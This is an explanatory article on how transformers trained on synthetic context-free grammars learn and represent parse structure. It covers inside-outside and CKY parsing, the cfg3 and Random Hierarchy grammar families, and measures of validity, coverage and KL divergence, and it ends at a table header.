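# How transformers learn synthetic context-free grammars and represent parse structure

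## Context-free grammars, parse trees and the algorithms that recover them

A context-free grammar is a finite set of rewriting rules that generates strings of symbols. Each string has at least one parse tree, a record of the rule that produced each part. Linguists use these grammars to describe how words group into phrases, and computer scientists use them to define programming languages. More recently, researchers have used them to study transformers, the neural networks behind current language models. They write an artificial grammar, sample many strings from it, train a transformer on the strings without their parse trees, and then examine the network's internal vectors. If the vectors encode the trees anyway, then learning to predict strings was enough to produce that encoding, and it makes sense to ask whether the network runs something like the parsing algorithms that computer scientists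 devised in the 1960s and 1970s.

Those algorithms compute different things, and much of the argument in this field turns on which of them a transformer resembles.

### Rules, derivations and trees

A grammar has two kinds of symbol. Terminals appear in the finished string. They are words in English, and in the experiments with transformers they are usually single tokens, the units a language model reads and predicts. Nonterminals are hidden symbols, such as "noun phrase", that rules rewrite into other symbols. *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a small English example in which NP (noun phrase) rewrites to Det Nominal, Nominal to Noun, Det to "a" and Noun to "flight". The sequence of rewritings from NP to "a flight" is a derivation, and drawing each symbol above the symbols that replaced it gives the parse tree. A grammar also names one nonterminal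 as the start symbol, and the grammar's language is the set of all terminal strings that can be derived from that symbol. The grammar is called context-free because the left-hand side of each rule is a single nonterminal, so the rule can be applied wherever that symbol appears, whatever its neighbors.

Grammars of English are too large to work through by hand. The following one is about as small as a grammar can be while still causing trouble. It has one nonterminal, S, one terminal, a, and two rules:

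```
S → S S    probability 0.3
S → a      probability 0.7
```

The numbers make it a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG), in which every rule has a probability and the probabilities of each nonterminal's rules add up to one. Sampling a string starts with S and replaces it with the right-hand side of one of its rules, drawn according to these probabilities, then repeats this for every remaining S until only a's are left. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (Cotterell, Svete and colleagues, 2024) defines the probability of a tree as the product of the probabilities of the rules in it, and the probability of a string as the sum of the probabilities of all trees that yield it.

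These definitions don't guarantee that sampling stops. In the example grammar it stops with probability one, because each S produces on average 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 new ones, so the expected number of S symbols shrinks toward zero. If the first rule had a probability of 0.6, the average would be 1.2, and a third of all derivations would grow forever. Cotterell and colleagues give the general test, which replaces the average with the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of such averages. Many of the synthetic grammars in this literature avoid the problem because their nonterminals are sorted into levels and the depth of the tree is fixed in advance.

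Now take the string "aaa". The grammar can derive it in two ways:

```
        S                    S
       / \                  / \
      S   S                S   S
     / \  |                |  / \
    S   S a                a S   S
    |   |                    |   |
    a   a                    a   a
```

Each tree uses the first rule twice and the second rule three times, so each has probability 0.3² × 0.7³ = 0.03087, and the string has probability 0.06174. The derivation replaces every nonterminal, so the string contains only the leaves of the tree, and a reader cannot tell from "aaa" alone whether the first two tokens or the last two are grouped together.

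A string is globally ambiguous if it has more than one parse tree. This is common in English. In "old men and women", an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "old" may describe only the men or both the men and the women. Local ambiguity is a weaker condition, in which a substring can be parsed in more than one way, although the rest of the string may rule out all but one. "Book" can be a noun or a verb, but in "Book the flight through Houston" the words that follow show that it is a verb. A grammar can have a lot of local ambiguity and almost no global ambiguity, and both can be measured.

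### Why nobody lists the trees

Parsing a string by listing every tree that yields it and comparing them is impractical, because the number of trees can grow exponentially with the string's length. In the grammar above, every way of bracketing the tokens in pairs is a legal tree, so there are 2 trees for three tokens, 5 for four, 4,862 for ten and about 1.8 billion for twenty. For 300 tokens, a moderate length in the synthetic experiments, there are roughly 10^176. Church and Patil warned in *Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* that quite natural English sentences may also have hundreds or even thousands of parse trees.

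A parser does not have to build every tree separately, because different trees share most of their parts. A span is a stretch of adjacent tokens, identified by its start and end positions. A string of n tokens has only n(n+1)/2 spans, or 210 for twenty tokens. Because the rules are context-free, whatever the parser finds about a span holds in every tree that contains it, so the parser can analyze each span once and store the result in a table. This is dynamic programming, and parsing researchers call the table a chart. It has one entry for each pair of span and nonterminal. To fill an entry, the parser tries every place to cut the span in two and looks up the two parts, which are shorter and therefore already in the chart. Twenty tokens give 1,330 combinations of span and cut, compared with 1.8 billion trees, and 300 tokens give about 4.5 million combinations. Eisner (2016), in *Inside-Outside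 and Forward-Backward Algorithms Are Just Backprop*, gives the running time as the cube of the length multiplied by the number of rules.

Cutting a span in two works only if rules have at most two symbols on the right. A grammar is in Chomsky normal form if each rule rewrites a nonterminal into either exactly two nonterminals or one terminal. The small grammar for S already has this form, and any other context-free grammar can be converted to it, leaving aside the empty string. For example, A → B C D becomes A → B X and X → C D, where X is a new symbol. The converted grammar generates the same strings, but its trees contain nodes that the original trees lack. The synthetic grammars often mix rules with two and three symbols on the right, so either the grammar must be converted or the parser must be allowed to cut a span in two places.

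### The inside pass

Collins, in *The Inside-Outside Algorithm*, a set of lecture notes, writes α(A, i, j) for the inside probability, that is, the probability that nonterminal A generates exactly the tokens from position i to position j. With q for the probability of a rule and xᵢ for the token at position i, the recursion is:

```
α(A, i, i) = q(A → xᵢ)

α(A, i, j) = Σ  q(A → B C) × α(B, i, k) × α(C, k+1, j)
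```

The sum runs over every rule that rewrites A into two nonterminals and every cut k from i to j−1. If the grammar has no rule A → xᵢ, the first line gives zero.

The chart for "aaa" fills up in three rounds. First, each single token gets 0.7 from the rule S → a. Next, each of the two spans of length two allows one cut and gets 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.147. Finally, the whole string allows two cuts, one after the first token and one after the second. Each contributes 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.147 = 0.03087, so the entry is 0.06174. This is the sum of the two trees' probabilities, computed without building either tree in full. Collins writes Z for this last entry, the inside probability of the start symbol over the full string.

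### The outside pass

An inside probability depends only on the tokens within its span, so the chart includes constituents that don't appear in any complete parse tree. In Jurafsky and Martin's chart for "Book the flight through Houston", for example, the entry for "Book" lists five categories. One of them is Nominal, the part of a noun phrase that follows the determiner. No tree for the sentence has a Nominal there, because "Book" is the first word and has no determiner before it.

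The outside probability supplies what is missing. Collins writes β(A, i, j) for the total probability of everything around a span, given that A fills it. One can picture a complete tree from which somebody has cut away the part below A; β adds up the probabilities of all such incomplete trees. It starts at the top, where β(S, 1, n) = 1 and every other nonterminal gets zero, and works down to shorter spans:

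```
β(A, i, j) = Σ  q(B → C A) × α(C, k, i−1) × β(B, k, j)
           + Σ  q(B → A C) × α(C, j+1, k) × β(B, i, k)
```

In the first line, A is the right child of some B, and k, the start of A's left sibling, runs from 1 to i−1. In the second line, A is the left child, and k, the end of its right sibling, runs from j+1 to n. Both lines use inside values, so the inside pass has to come first.

For the first two tokens of "aaa", the first line is empty because no tokens precede them. The second line has one term, in which the rule is S → S S, the right sibling is the third token, and the parent is the whole string. The outside probability is therefore 0.3 × 0.7 × 1 = 0.21. Multiplying inside by outside gives 0.147 × 0.21 = 0.03087, the total probability of all trees in which an S covers the first two tokens. The only such tree is the left one in the drawing. Dividing by Z gives the posterior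 probability that the span is a constituent given the string, which is 0.03087 / 0.06174, or one half.

| Span | Inside | Outside | Inside × outside | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| each single token | 0.7 | 0.0882 | 0.06174 | 1 |
| tokens 1–2 | 0.147 | 0.21 | 0.03087 | 1/2 |
| tokens 2–3 | 0.147 | 0.21 | 0.03087 | 1/2 |
| tokens 1–3 | 0.06174 | 1 | 0.06174 | 1 |

Following Eisner, the 0.21 can also be read as a derivative. Z is a polynomial in the inside values, and an entry's outside value is the derivative of Z with respect to its inside value. If the inside value of the first span increases by a small amount, Z increases by 0.21 times that amount. The outside pass is therefore an instance of backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients in neural networks, and it increases the running time only by a constant factor.

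Notation and terminology vary. Eisner uses β for inside and α for outside. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2023) follows Collins's letters but uses "marginal probability" for the product of inside and outside before dividing by Z. Dividing by Z doesn't change how spans rank within a sentence, because Z is the same for all of them, but it can change how spans from different sentences rank against each other.

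### Recognition, one best tree, and sums over trees

The same chart can serve three purposes, depending on what one writes in it.

A recognizer determines whether a string is in the language. For each span of the string, it records only which nonterminals can produce that span, and it accepts if the start symbol can produce the full string. Jurafsky and Martin first present the CKY algorithm, named after Cocke, Kasami and Younger, as a recognizer. It becomes a parser when each entry also stores pointers to the two smaller entries it was built from, so that a tree can be recovered by following the pointers down from the start symbol.

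With probabilities in the chart, CKY can return a highest-scoring tree by keeping only the best way to build each entry. This means replacing the sum in the recursion for α with a maximum. Over the whole of "aaa" the maximum is 0.03087, and since the two trees tie, an arbitrary convention determines which one is returned. Used this way, CKY returns a single tree, in which the first two tokens either form a constituent or do not. The same is true for a string of ten a's, even though the returned tree holds only 1/4,862 of the probability.

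The inside-outside algorithm sums over all possible trees and returns span probabilities rather than a tree, giving the disputed span a probability of one half. Zhao and colleagues then build a tree from these probabilities with Goodman's labelled-recall algorithm, which picks the tree whose spans have the largest total score. This objective differs from maximizing the probability of the whole tree, so the chosen tree need not be the most probable one.

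Where each string has exactly one tree, the difference between the maximum and the sum disappears at the top of the chart. Where strings are ambiguous it decides what a language model should be doing, because predicting tokens calls for sums. Suppose that somebody hides the token at position i of a string and asks for the probability that it is w. The answer is proportional to

```
Σ  β(A, i, i) × q(A → w)
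```

summed over all nonterminals A, and the outside values in it depend only on the tokens that remain visible. No better prediction exists, and Zhao and colleagues prove as much for masked training. A network that reached this optimum would never have had to choose a tree. Failing to find the CKY parse inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network has not learned the grammar.

### As much of the transformer as the argument needs

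A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the sequence of vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) train networks modeled on GPT-2 small (OpenAI, 2019), with 12 layers and 768-dimensional hidden states.

Each transformer layer has an attention step followed by a small feed-forward network. For each position, an attention head computes a weight for each of the other positions, multiplies their vectors by a learned matrix, and adds up the results in proportion to the weights. The weights depend on the vectors and usually on how far apart the positions are. A layer contains several heads, which do this in parallel with different matrices. The feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. Information moves between positions only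 through attention, so if a transformer combines two neighboring spans into a longer one, as a chart parser does, attention has to carry the information between them.

A transformer has no built-in chart. A string of 300 tokens has 45,150 spans, but the transformer has only 300 vectors per layer, so any chart entries it computes have to share those vectors. Researchers look for these entries with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a given quantity from the hidden states.

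Training comes in two main forms. A next-token model, such as GPT, learns to predict each token by attending only to earlier positions. A masked model, such as BERT, learns to predict a hidden token from the tokens on both sides of it. Both forms of training lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct token. This loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal those of the grammar.

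A next-token model is given only the start of a string, so computing the correct probabilities requires a different sum from the one above, taken over every way of finishing the string. The grammar for S is simple enough to do this by hand. A string ends after one token with probability 0.7. Strings of exactly two tokens account for 0.147 of the remaining 0.3, so after "aa" the string ends with probability 0.147 / 0.3 = 0.49. After "aaa" the probability is 0.06174 / 0.153, or about 0.40. A perfectly trained network would output these probabilities, and multiplying its predictions along a string would give the string's probability under the grammar. For "aa", this is 1 × 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.147.

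*Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models* (Parley, 2026) uses an intermediate arrangement in which the network reads all but the last token of a string and predicts only that token. Because the missing token has a fixed place in an otherwise complete string, inside-outside gives the exact answer. The algorithm treats all tokens as equally likely in the last position, and the outside values there, scaled to add up to one, are the correct prediction.

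### Why artificial grammars

An experimenter who writes the grammar can calculate the true probability of the next token. Parley averages the exact last-token probabilities over strings to obtain the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, and can then measure how far a network is from it at any point in training. For English, nobody can write down the true probabilities, so researchers can rank two models by their loss but cannot say how much either still has to learn.

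Parse trees are also more reliable for an artificial grammar than for natural text, because the sampler records each tree as it generates the string. Trees for natural text usually come from a treebank, which in most cases is the output of a parser that linguists have corrected by hand, and which reflects their decisions about what a phrase is. The Penn Treebank analyzes English so flatly that Jurafsky and Martin count about 4,500 different rules for expanding a verb phrase. Strings from an artificial grammar can still be ambiguous. The sampler records which of the two trees produced a particular "aaa", but the string doesn't contain that information, so 50 percent is the best accuracy a probe could be expected to reach on that question.

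Allen-Zhu and Li give another reason for using context-free grammars. They argue that showing how a network performs a task requires a known algorithm to compare with the network's internal states, and that most of what large language models do has no known algorithm. Context-free parsing has a textbook algorithm that is still hard to carry out, and the experimenter can set the difficulty by changing the grammar's rules.

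In ordinary text, syntax is correlated with meaning. A reader who knows what elephants and pajamas are will attach "in my pajamas" to the right phrase with little help from grammar, and a probe that recovers trees from a model of English may be picking up such knowledge. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Maudslay and Cotterell, which tested probes on grammatical but senseless sentences and found that parsing scores fell markedly. To address this, Zhao and colleagues train on text sampled from a PCFG fitted to English, in which the choice of each word depends only on the nonterminal directly above it. The words still indicate their likely parts of speech. The strings of Allen-Zhu and Li lack even this cue, because the only terminals in their example grammar are the digits 1, 2 and 3, and each appears under several different nonterminals.

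## The synthetic grammars and what makes them hard

Allen-Zhu and Li's grammars are hard partly because their strings are made of three different digits, which give almost no clue to the tree above them. Grammars can also be hard because their strings are long, their trees are deep, or their rules are recursive. These properties are separate from each other and from ambiguity, although discussions of this work often conflate them. A network that copes with one may still fail on another.

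### Length, depth, recursion and ambiguity

Depth, the number of rewriting steps between the start symbol and the tokens, makes a grammar harder when nonterminals have a choice of rules, because a choice near the top constrains tokens that lie far apart at the bottom. Without such choices, the grammar generates only one string, and greater length or depth adds little difficulty. For example, a grammar whose only rule rewrites S as five hundred a's generates one long, predictable string, and a grammar with six levels and a single doubling rule for each symbol generates one string of 64 tokens.

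A grammar is recursive if some nonterminal can appear below itself, as in this one:

```
B → ( B )
B → x
```

This grammar generates x, (x), ((x)) and so on. A reader must count the open brackets, and the count has no upper bound, but the parse tree is never ambiguous. Allen-Zhu and Li set aside bracket matching and programming languages such as Python because a greedy parser can handle them. Such a parser commits to each constituent as soon as it sees one and never goes back.

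Ambiguity is what defeats a greedy parser. The following rules come from the bottom of an example grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print, where 7, 8 and 9 are nonterminals and 1, 2 and 3 are tokens:

```
7 → 2 2 1
8 → 1 2
8 → 3 3 1
9 → 3 3
```

Suppose that a constituent begins at the first token of 3 3 1 2. It could be an 8 covering 3 3 1, with the 2 starting a new constituent, or a 9 covering 3 3, followed by an 8 covering 1 2. The only rule at this level whose right-hand side starts with a 2 is 7 → 2 2 1, so the first reading fails if the fifth token is a 1 or a 3. If the fifth token is a 2, the sixth determines the reading, since 3 3 1 2 2 1 must be an 8 and a 7, while 3 3 1 2 2 2 must begin with a 9 and an 8. Two more tokens are enough to resolve this local ambiguity, but higher in the tree the competing constituents are dozens of tokens long, and the evidence can be correspondingly far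 away.

Global ambiguity, as in the two trees for "aaa", is what remains when there is nothing further to read. To measure how much of it a grammar has, researchers use the conditional entropy of trees given strings:

```
H(tree | string) = − average of log [ p(tree, string) / p(string) ]
```

Conditional entropy is an average over trees sampled from the grammar together with their strings. In the grammar behind "aaa" (S → S S with probability 0.3, S → a with probability 0.7), the strings "a" and "aa" have one tree each and so add no uncertainty. "aaa" has one bit of uncertainty, and a string of four a's, which has five equally probable trees, has 2.3 bits. The average, weighted by the probability of each string, is about 0.6 bits. It is low because 70 percent of the strings are a single a, even though longer strings have thousands of trees. Conditional entropy also doesn't measure local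 ambiguity, so a grammar can have zero conditional entropy and still require a full chart to parse.

### The cfg3 family

Allen-Zhu and Li's main grammars, the cfg3 family, sort their symbols into seven levels. The root is alone on the first level and the tokens are on the seventh. Each rule rewrites a symbol as two or three symbols of the next level, and all the rules of a given nonterminal are equally probable. Six rewriting steps produce strings of at least 64 and at most 3⁶ = 729 tokens. In the five hard versions, every level below the root has only three symbols. These versions differ mainly in the number of rules per nonterminal, and Allen-Zhu and Li rank them in this order, easiest first:

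| Grammar | Rules per nonterminal | Median length |
|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 2, with no symbol next to a copy of itself in a rule | 278 |
| cfg3i | 2 | 307 |
| cfg3h | 2 or 3 | 238 |
| cfg3g | 3 | 258 |
| cfg3f | 3 or 4 | 247 |

Difficulty increases down the table and length does not. The hardest grammar has shorter strings than the easiest, at least at the median.

Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that cfg3f generates more than 10⁸⁰ strings. There are more than 10¹⁴⁰ sequences of 300 or more digits, so random guessing has practically no chance of producing a valid one. They place cfg3f at the limit of what GPT-2 small can learn. Its ambiguity is nevertheless almost entirely local, so a parser that sees the whole string can, with high probability, determine every nonterminal above every token.

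### Why fewer symbols make a grammar harder

The family also has two easy members. One of them, cfg3e1, has 3, 9, 27, 81, 27 and 9 symbols on the levels below the root. It shares its depth, its rule lengths and its maximum string length with cfg3f, and neither grammar is recursive, so the comparison comes close to isolating ambiguity. For the original GPT-2 design, the KL divergence, which measures how far the network's predictions lie from the grammar's true probabilities, is 0.00455 on cfg3f and 0.00019 on cfg3e1. A newer design, in which attention depends on the relative distance between tokens, narrows the gap to 0.00043 against 0.00014 but does not close it. (One appendix passage and one figure caption in the paper state the effect of symbol count the wrong way round. The results and the rest of the text agree that more symbols make learning easier.)

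Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation is that having many symbols lets a greedy parser succeed. Suppose that every nonterminal has one rule of length two and that no two nonterminals share a right-hand side. With three symbols per level, three of the nine possible pairs are then legal constituents on every level below the root. A false constituent near the bottom therefore has a good chance of combining with a neighbor, and so does the larger false constituent that results. In cfg3e1, under the same assumptions, a third of the pairs are also legal at the token level, but only 1 in 9 are legal one level up, and 1 in 243 above that. False constituents still form among the tokens, but they are much less likely to combine with neighbors at higher levels.

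English is closer to cfg3e1. Allen-Zhu and Li derived a grammar from the Penn Treebank, dropping every rule that occurs fewer than 50 times. Its terminals are part-of-speech tags, such as "plural noun", whereas the Treebank grammar that Zhao and colleagues used generates words. It has 30 tags, 14 nonterminals and 156 rules, 65 of which expand the noun phrase. The grammar is recursive, since one rule places a quoted sentence inside a sentence. It is also easy to parse locally. For instance, an adverb followed by an adjective can only belong to an adjective phrase. A network with about 135,000 parameters learns to generate valid strings roughly 95 percent of the time, while networks much smaller than GPT-2 small (86 million parameters in these experiments) fail on cfg3f. This contrast is less informative than the one with cfg3e1, because the Treebank strings average only 28 tokens and length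 may explain part of the difference.

### Random grammars with measured ambiguity

The number of terminals can be a poor guide to how hard a grammar is, as a different set of grammars shows. In *Approximating CKY with Transformers*, Khalighinejad, Liu and Wiseman (2023) generated random PCFGs using Clark and Fijalkow's 2021 method. The experimenter chooses the number of nonterminals, terminals, binary rules and lexical rules, which rewrite a nonterminal as a word. A program draws a random grammar with those counts, then repeatedly re-estimates the rule probabilities with the expectation-maximization algorithm until the string lengths resemble those in the Penn Treebank.

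The three grammars in the study each have 20 nonterminals, 5,000 terminals and 5,000 lexical rules. They have 100, 400 and 800 binary rules respectively. Khalighinejad and colleagues capped the strings at 30 tokens, and the average length is 18. They estimated conditional entropies of 0.35, 3.99 and 9.74 from 1,000 sampled trees per grammar. Transformers trained to parse these grammars do worse as the entropy rises. An entropy of 9.74 corresponds to about 850 equally likely trees per string if the unit is bits, and to more if it was calculated with natural logarithms.

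A terminal in these grammars has one lexical rule on average, so the words narrow down their categories much more than the digits of cfg3f do. The ambiguity comes from the rules above the words, because many of them share the same few pairs of nonterminals. Twenty nonterminals form 400 ordered pairs, and with 800 binary rules each pair has two possible parents on average. Even a parser that knows a constituent's boundaries and its two parts may therefore be unable to determine its category. Consistent with this, Khalighinejad and colleagues found that adding nonterminals reduced the ambiguity.

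### A grammar with a dial for ambiguity

In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) made the density of rules a parameter. They started from the Random Hierarchy Model, a layered grammar with randomly drawn rules that Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2024. All rules of that model have the same number of symbols on the right, so all strings have the same length and the same tree shape. With three levels of binary rules, for example, tokens one and two always form a constituent. A learner has to work out the labels on the tree but not find the constituents, so Parley and colleagues say that the model requires no parsing.

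The varying-tree version mixes rules of length two and three. It has L levels of rules and v symbols on every level. Each nonterminal has m₂ = f·v binary rules and m₃ = f·v² ternary rules, with right-hand sides drawn at random from the v² possible pairs and v³ possible triples. No two nonterminals on a level share a right-hand side, so the v nonterminals together use f·v² pairs and f·v³ triples. The parameter f is therefore the fraction of possible pairs, and of possible triples, that are legal. In the experiments, each rewriting is binary or ternary with equal probability.

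When v is 16 and f is 1/4, each nonterminal has 4 binary and 64 ternary rules. If a b c is a true constituent, the pair a b is also legal with probability 1/4, and c could then begin the next constituent. A nonterminal produces a particular one of its triples with probability 1/2 × 1/64 = 1/128. It produces a particular one of its pairs with probability 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, and the next symbol is c about once in 16 times, which again gives 1/128. So when both readings exist, the three symbols alone don't favor either. Both exist with probability f, which means one case out of 16 if f is 1/16 and four out of five if f is 0.8.

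Whether these local confusions add up to a second complete tree depends partly on the number of possible tree shapes. Each node above the tokens has two or three children, so a tree of depth one has two possible shapes. At depth two, each child of the top node also has two possible shapes, which gives 2² + 2³ = 12. There are 12² + 12³ = 1,872 shapes at depth three and about 6.6 billion at depth four. A string's length rules out most of them. Only two of the twelve shapes at depth two yield five tokens, grouped as two plus three or three plus two. In an example from Parley and colleagues, the string "efdef" fits both shapes, as ef followed by def or efd followed by ef, and the two trees have different labels at the top.

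A given string and tree shape allow at most one labeling of the nodes, because every pair or triple has at most one parent. Each internal node of a wrong shape has a legal label with probability about f, so a wrong shape with n internal nodes can be fully labeled with probability about fⁿ. For strings of typical length, the number of shapes grows roughly as 2ⁿ. The expected number of wrong trees is therefore about (2f)ⁿ, which shrinks toward zero with depth if f is below one half and grows without limit if f is above it. Parley and colleagues offer this as a rough argument, since it ignores wrong trees that reuse parts of the right one. For realistic values of v, their calculations show a gradual crossover between these two regimes.

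They therefore trained networks in three regimes. At f = 1/v there is little ambiguity of any kind, at f = 1/4 the ambiguity is only local, and at f = 0.6 or 0.8 it is also global. Their definition of global ambiguity is narrower than the usual one. Because the networks' task is to name the symbol at the top of the tree, they count two trees for the same string as an ambiguity only if the top symbols differ, and they measure global ambiguity as the entropy of the top symbol given the string.

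In the grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print, four of the nine possible pairs of digits are legal constituents. If we treat this fraction as f, then f is just under one half, which fits their observation that the cfg3 grammars are ambiguous locally but hardly at all globally.

### Layered grammars and recursive ones

Both cfg3 and the Random Hierarchy Model are layered, which means that a symbol on one level rewrites only into symbols of the next. Allen-Zhu and Li chose this design to obtain what they call a canonical representation. Every token in a layered grammar has exactly one ancestor on each level, so an experimenter can ask of any token in any string which of the three symbols on level four, say, is above it. They also gave all the rules of a nonterminal equal probability, because rare rules would require larger networks and longer training, and a network that had learned them imperfectly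 would be harder to interpret. They don't claim that their results hold for all context-free grammars.

An appendix loosens the design with fifteen more grammars that allow rules of length one. Such a rule rewrites one symbol as a single other symbol, so the tree gains a level without branching. Merging the two nodes puts tokens at different depths and makes the tree look unbalanced, as English parse trees do.

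- The cfg8 grammars keep seven levels and use rules of length one, two and three.
- The cfg0 grammars have eleven levels and rules of length one or two.
- The cfg9 grammars have four symbols per level and let only one nonterminal on each level have a rule of length one.

The first two families are globally ambiguous, so most tokens have no unique set of ancestors to probe for. For cfg9, Allen-Zhu and Li kept generating grammars until the sampled strings had unique parses. GPT-2 small learns all three families almost perfectly, especially with newer ways of encoding position.

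Extra ambiguity does not always make a grammar harder to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li added a fourth terminal to the two versions of cfg8 with the most rules, because with three terminals a random string would have been only a few edits away from a valid one. If a grammar accepts nearly every string, a network has little to learn about validity, even if the parse trees are impossible to recover.

In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026) design a small set of grammars by hand, deliberately including recursion, and train scaled-down GPT models on them. They study how each grammar divides into subgrammars, which are smaller grammars that generate parts of its strings. In one example, the start symbol always rewrites as three subgrammars in a row. In another, it rewrites as just one of the three, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. They prove that every context-free grammar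 has a unique decomposition into subgrammars, which can be drawn as a graph with arrows from each subgrammar to the ones inside it. An arrow from a subgrammar back to itself marks recursion, and layered grammars have no such arrows.

| Family | Rewriting steps | Recursion | Ambiguity | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b to cfg3f | 6 | none | strong locally, slight globally | medians 238 to 307, at most 729 |
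| cfg3e1, cfg3e2 | 6 | none | weak | at most 729 |
| cfg8 | up to 6 | none | local and global | at most 729 |
| cfg9 | up to 6 | none | local, slight globally | at most 729 |
| cfg0 | up to 10 | none | local and global | at most 1,024 |
| Penn Treebank grammar | no fixed number | yes | weak locally | average 28 |
| Random PCFGs | no fixed number | possible, within 30 tokens | global, entropy 0.35 to 9.74 | average 18, at most 30 |
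| Random Hierarchy Model | L | none | none | the same for every string |
| Varying-tree version | L (2 or 3 for transformers) | none | set by f | 2ᴸ to 3ᴸ, typically 2.5ᴸ |
| Schulz and colleagues | no fixed number if recursive | in some | not a design variable | no upper limit if recursive |

### What a finite language can test

No symbol in a layered grammar can contain itself, so the grammar's strings have a maximum length and its language is finite. Schulz and colleagues point this out about the fixed-tree grammars from earlier work by Cagnetta and Wyart, and it also applies to cfg3 and all fifteen appendix grammars, including those with unbalanced trees.

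The grammars generate a finite number of strings, but too many to memorize. Allen-Zhu and Li calculate that a grammar with four rules per nonterminal allows at least 4¹⁰⁰ trees for strings of 300 tokens, and their networks are trained on a total of 4.9 billion tokens. A network that reliably completes new prefixes from cfg3f almost certainly was not trained on those strings, and it is hard to see how it could succeed without some form of hierarchical processing.

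A layered grammar is still less demanding to learn than a recursive one. Each level of cfg3 has its own symbols and rules, so a network can learn the rules of level five separately from those of level six. GPT-2 small has twelve layers, which would allow two for each of the six rewriting steps. With a recursive rule such as B → ( B ), the network has to apply the same rule at every depth, including depths that never occurred in training and depths greater than its number of layers. The languages that Allen-Zhu and Li describe as recursive are so only in the loose sense that every level repeats the same kind of step, so a network could learn cfg3f perfectly and still miscount nested brackets.

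## How to tell whether a model has learned the whole distribution

A network has learned the whole distribution only if it produces each string with the probability the grammar gives it. A network that repeated one valid string of cfg3f forever would never break a rule, but it would miss the rest of the language. Another network might be able to produce every valid string, but produce some of them a thousand times too often. Allen-Zhu and Li measured how well networks the size of GPT-2 small obey the rules, cover the language and match its probabilities.

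### Validity, coverage and probability

Completion accuracy measures validity. The experimenter draws a new string from the grammar, gives the network the first c tokens, and lets it finish the string by sampling one token at a time from its own predictions. A parser that has the grammar's rules checks the result. Allen-Zhu and Li used c = 0 and c = 50. The memorizing network would score 100 percent at c = 0 but fail at c = 50, because a 50-token prefix is almost certainly new and the completion has to fit it. High accuracy doesn't show coverage, since a network could complete a given prefix the same way every time. The test is strict because a typical string in cfg3f has about 250 tokens and one wrong token usually makes it invalid. An error rate of one token in a thousand would spoil about 22 percent of the strings.

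Coverage is harder to measure because nobody can list 10⁸⁰ strings. One way to estimate it is to measure the entropy of the network's output, by sampling strings from the network and averaging −log₂ of the probability it gave each one. A source with 2ᴴ equally likely outputs has an entropy of H bits, so the result indicates roughly how many strings the network regularly generates. It doesn't indicate whether they are the right strings, because invalid strings raise the entropy too.

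The other estimate uses the birthday paradox, the fact that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. M samples form about M²/2 pairs. If a source has N equally likely outputs, each pair matches with probability 1/N, so the expected number of matches is about M²/(2N). Unequal probabilities only make matches more common. So if a sample contains no matches, N is probably at least on the order of M². For 20,000 samples, M² is 4 × 10⁸, the bound Allen-Zhu and Li give for cfg3f.

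Allen-Zhu and Li parsed 20,000 valid outputs and compared sequences of nonterminals partway down the tree, for example those four levels below the root. They did not compare whole strings, because a network could reuse a single arrangement of nonterminals and vary only the digits at the bottom. The bound is good only up to a constant factor. A source with exactly 4 × 10⁸ equally likely outputs would show no match in 61 percent of such samples, and one with half as many would show none in 37 percent. At the usual 5 percent level, a sample without matches rules out only sources with fewer than about 7 × 10⁷ outputs. Allen-Zhu and Li remark that 4 × 10⁸ exceeds the network's 86 million parameters, but 7 × 10⁷ does not. The test can rule out a small memorized set of arrangements of nonterminals, but a network could pass it while missing half the language.

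KL divergence compares the probabilities themselves. At each position in strings drawn from the grammar, the experimenter computes

```
Σ  P(t | prefix) × log [ P(t | prefix) / Q(t | prefix) ]
```

where P is the grammar's probability, Q is the network's, and t runs over the terminals and the end of the string. The reported figure is the average over positions and strings. Suppose that after some prefix the grammar allows 1 and 3 with equal probability and forbids 2, and the network gives them 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The divergence at that position is log(0.5 / 0.49), or about 0.02 with natural logarithms.

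A network's divergence sets a lower bound on how often it produces valid strings. If a network gives valid strings a total probability of v, it underestimates their probabilities on average by a factor of at least 1/v, so its divergence is at least log(1/v) per string. A network with a divergence of D per string must therefore produce valid strings at least e⁻ᴰ of the time. Measurements on the Penn Treebank grammar are consistent with this bound. The network with 135,000 parameters has a divergence below 0.01 per token, which at 28 tokens per string guarantees about 75 percent validity, and its measured accuracy is about 95 percent. A network ten times as large has a divergence of around 0.001 per token, which guarantees about 97 percent validity, and its measured accuracy is 99 percent.

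### Five ways of handling position

Allen-Zhu and Li joined sampled strings end to end, with markers between them, and cut the result at random places into windows of 512 tokens. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 96 windows each, a total of 4.9 billion freshly sampled tokens. A fixed training set of 100 million tokens led to similar conclusions. They trained each network only once, so small differences between networks may be due to chance.

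The networks differ in how attention uses position:

- The original GPT-2 has absolute positions. It adds a learned vector to each token according to the token's place in the window.
- In the relative version, the attention weight between two tokens includes a learned term for the distance between them.
- The rotary version rotates the vectors that attention compares, by an angle proportional to position, so that the result of the comparison depends on distance. It trains faster than the relative version.
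- In the position-only version, the weights depend on distance and nothing else. They are learned, but they are the same for every string.
- In the uniform version, the weights are fixed in advance. Each layer has eight heads, which take plain averages over the previous 1, 3, 7, 15, 31, 63, 127 and 255 tokens. Its hidden states are somewhat larger than the others', with 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

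| Version | KL, cfg3b | KL, cfg3h | KL, cfg3g | KL, cfg3f | Entropy in bits, cfg3f |
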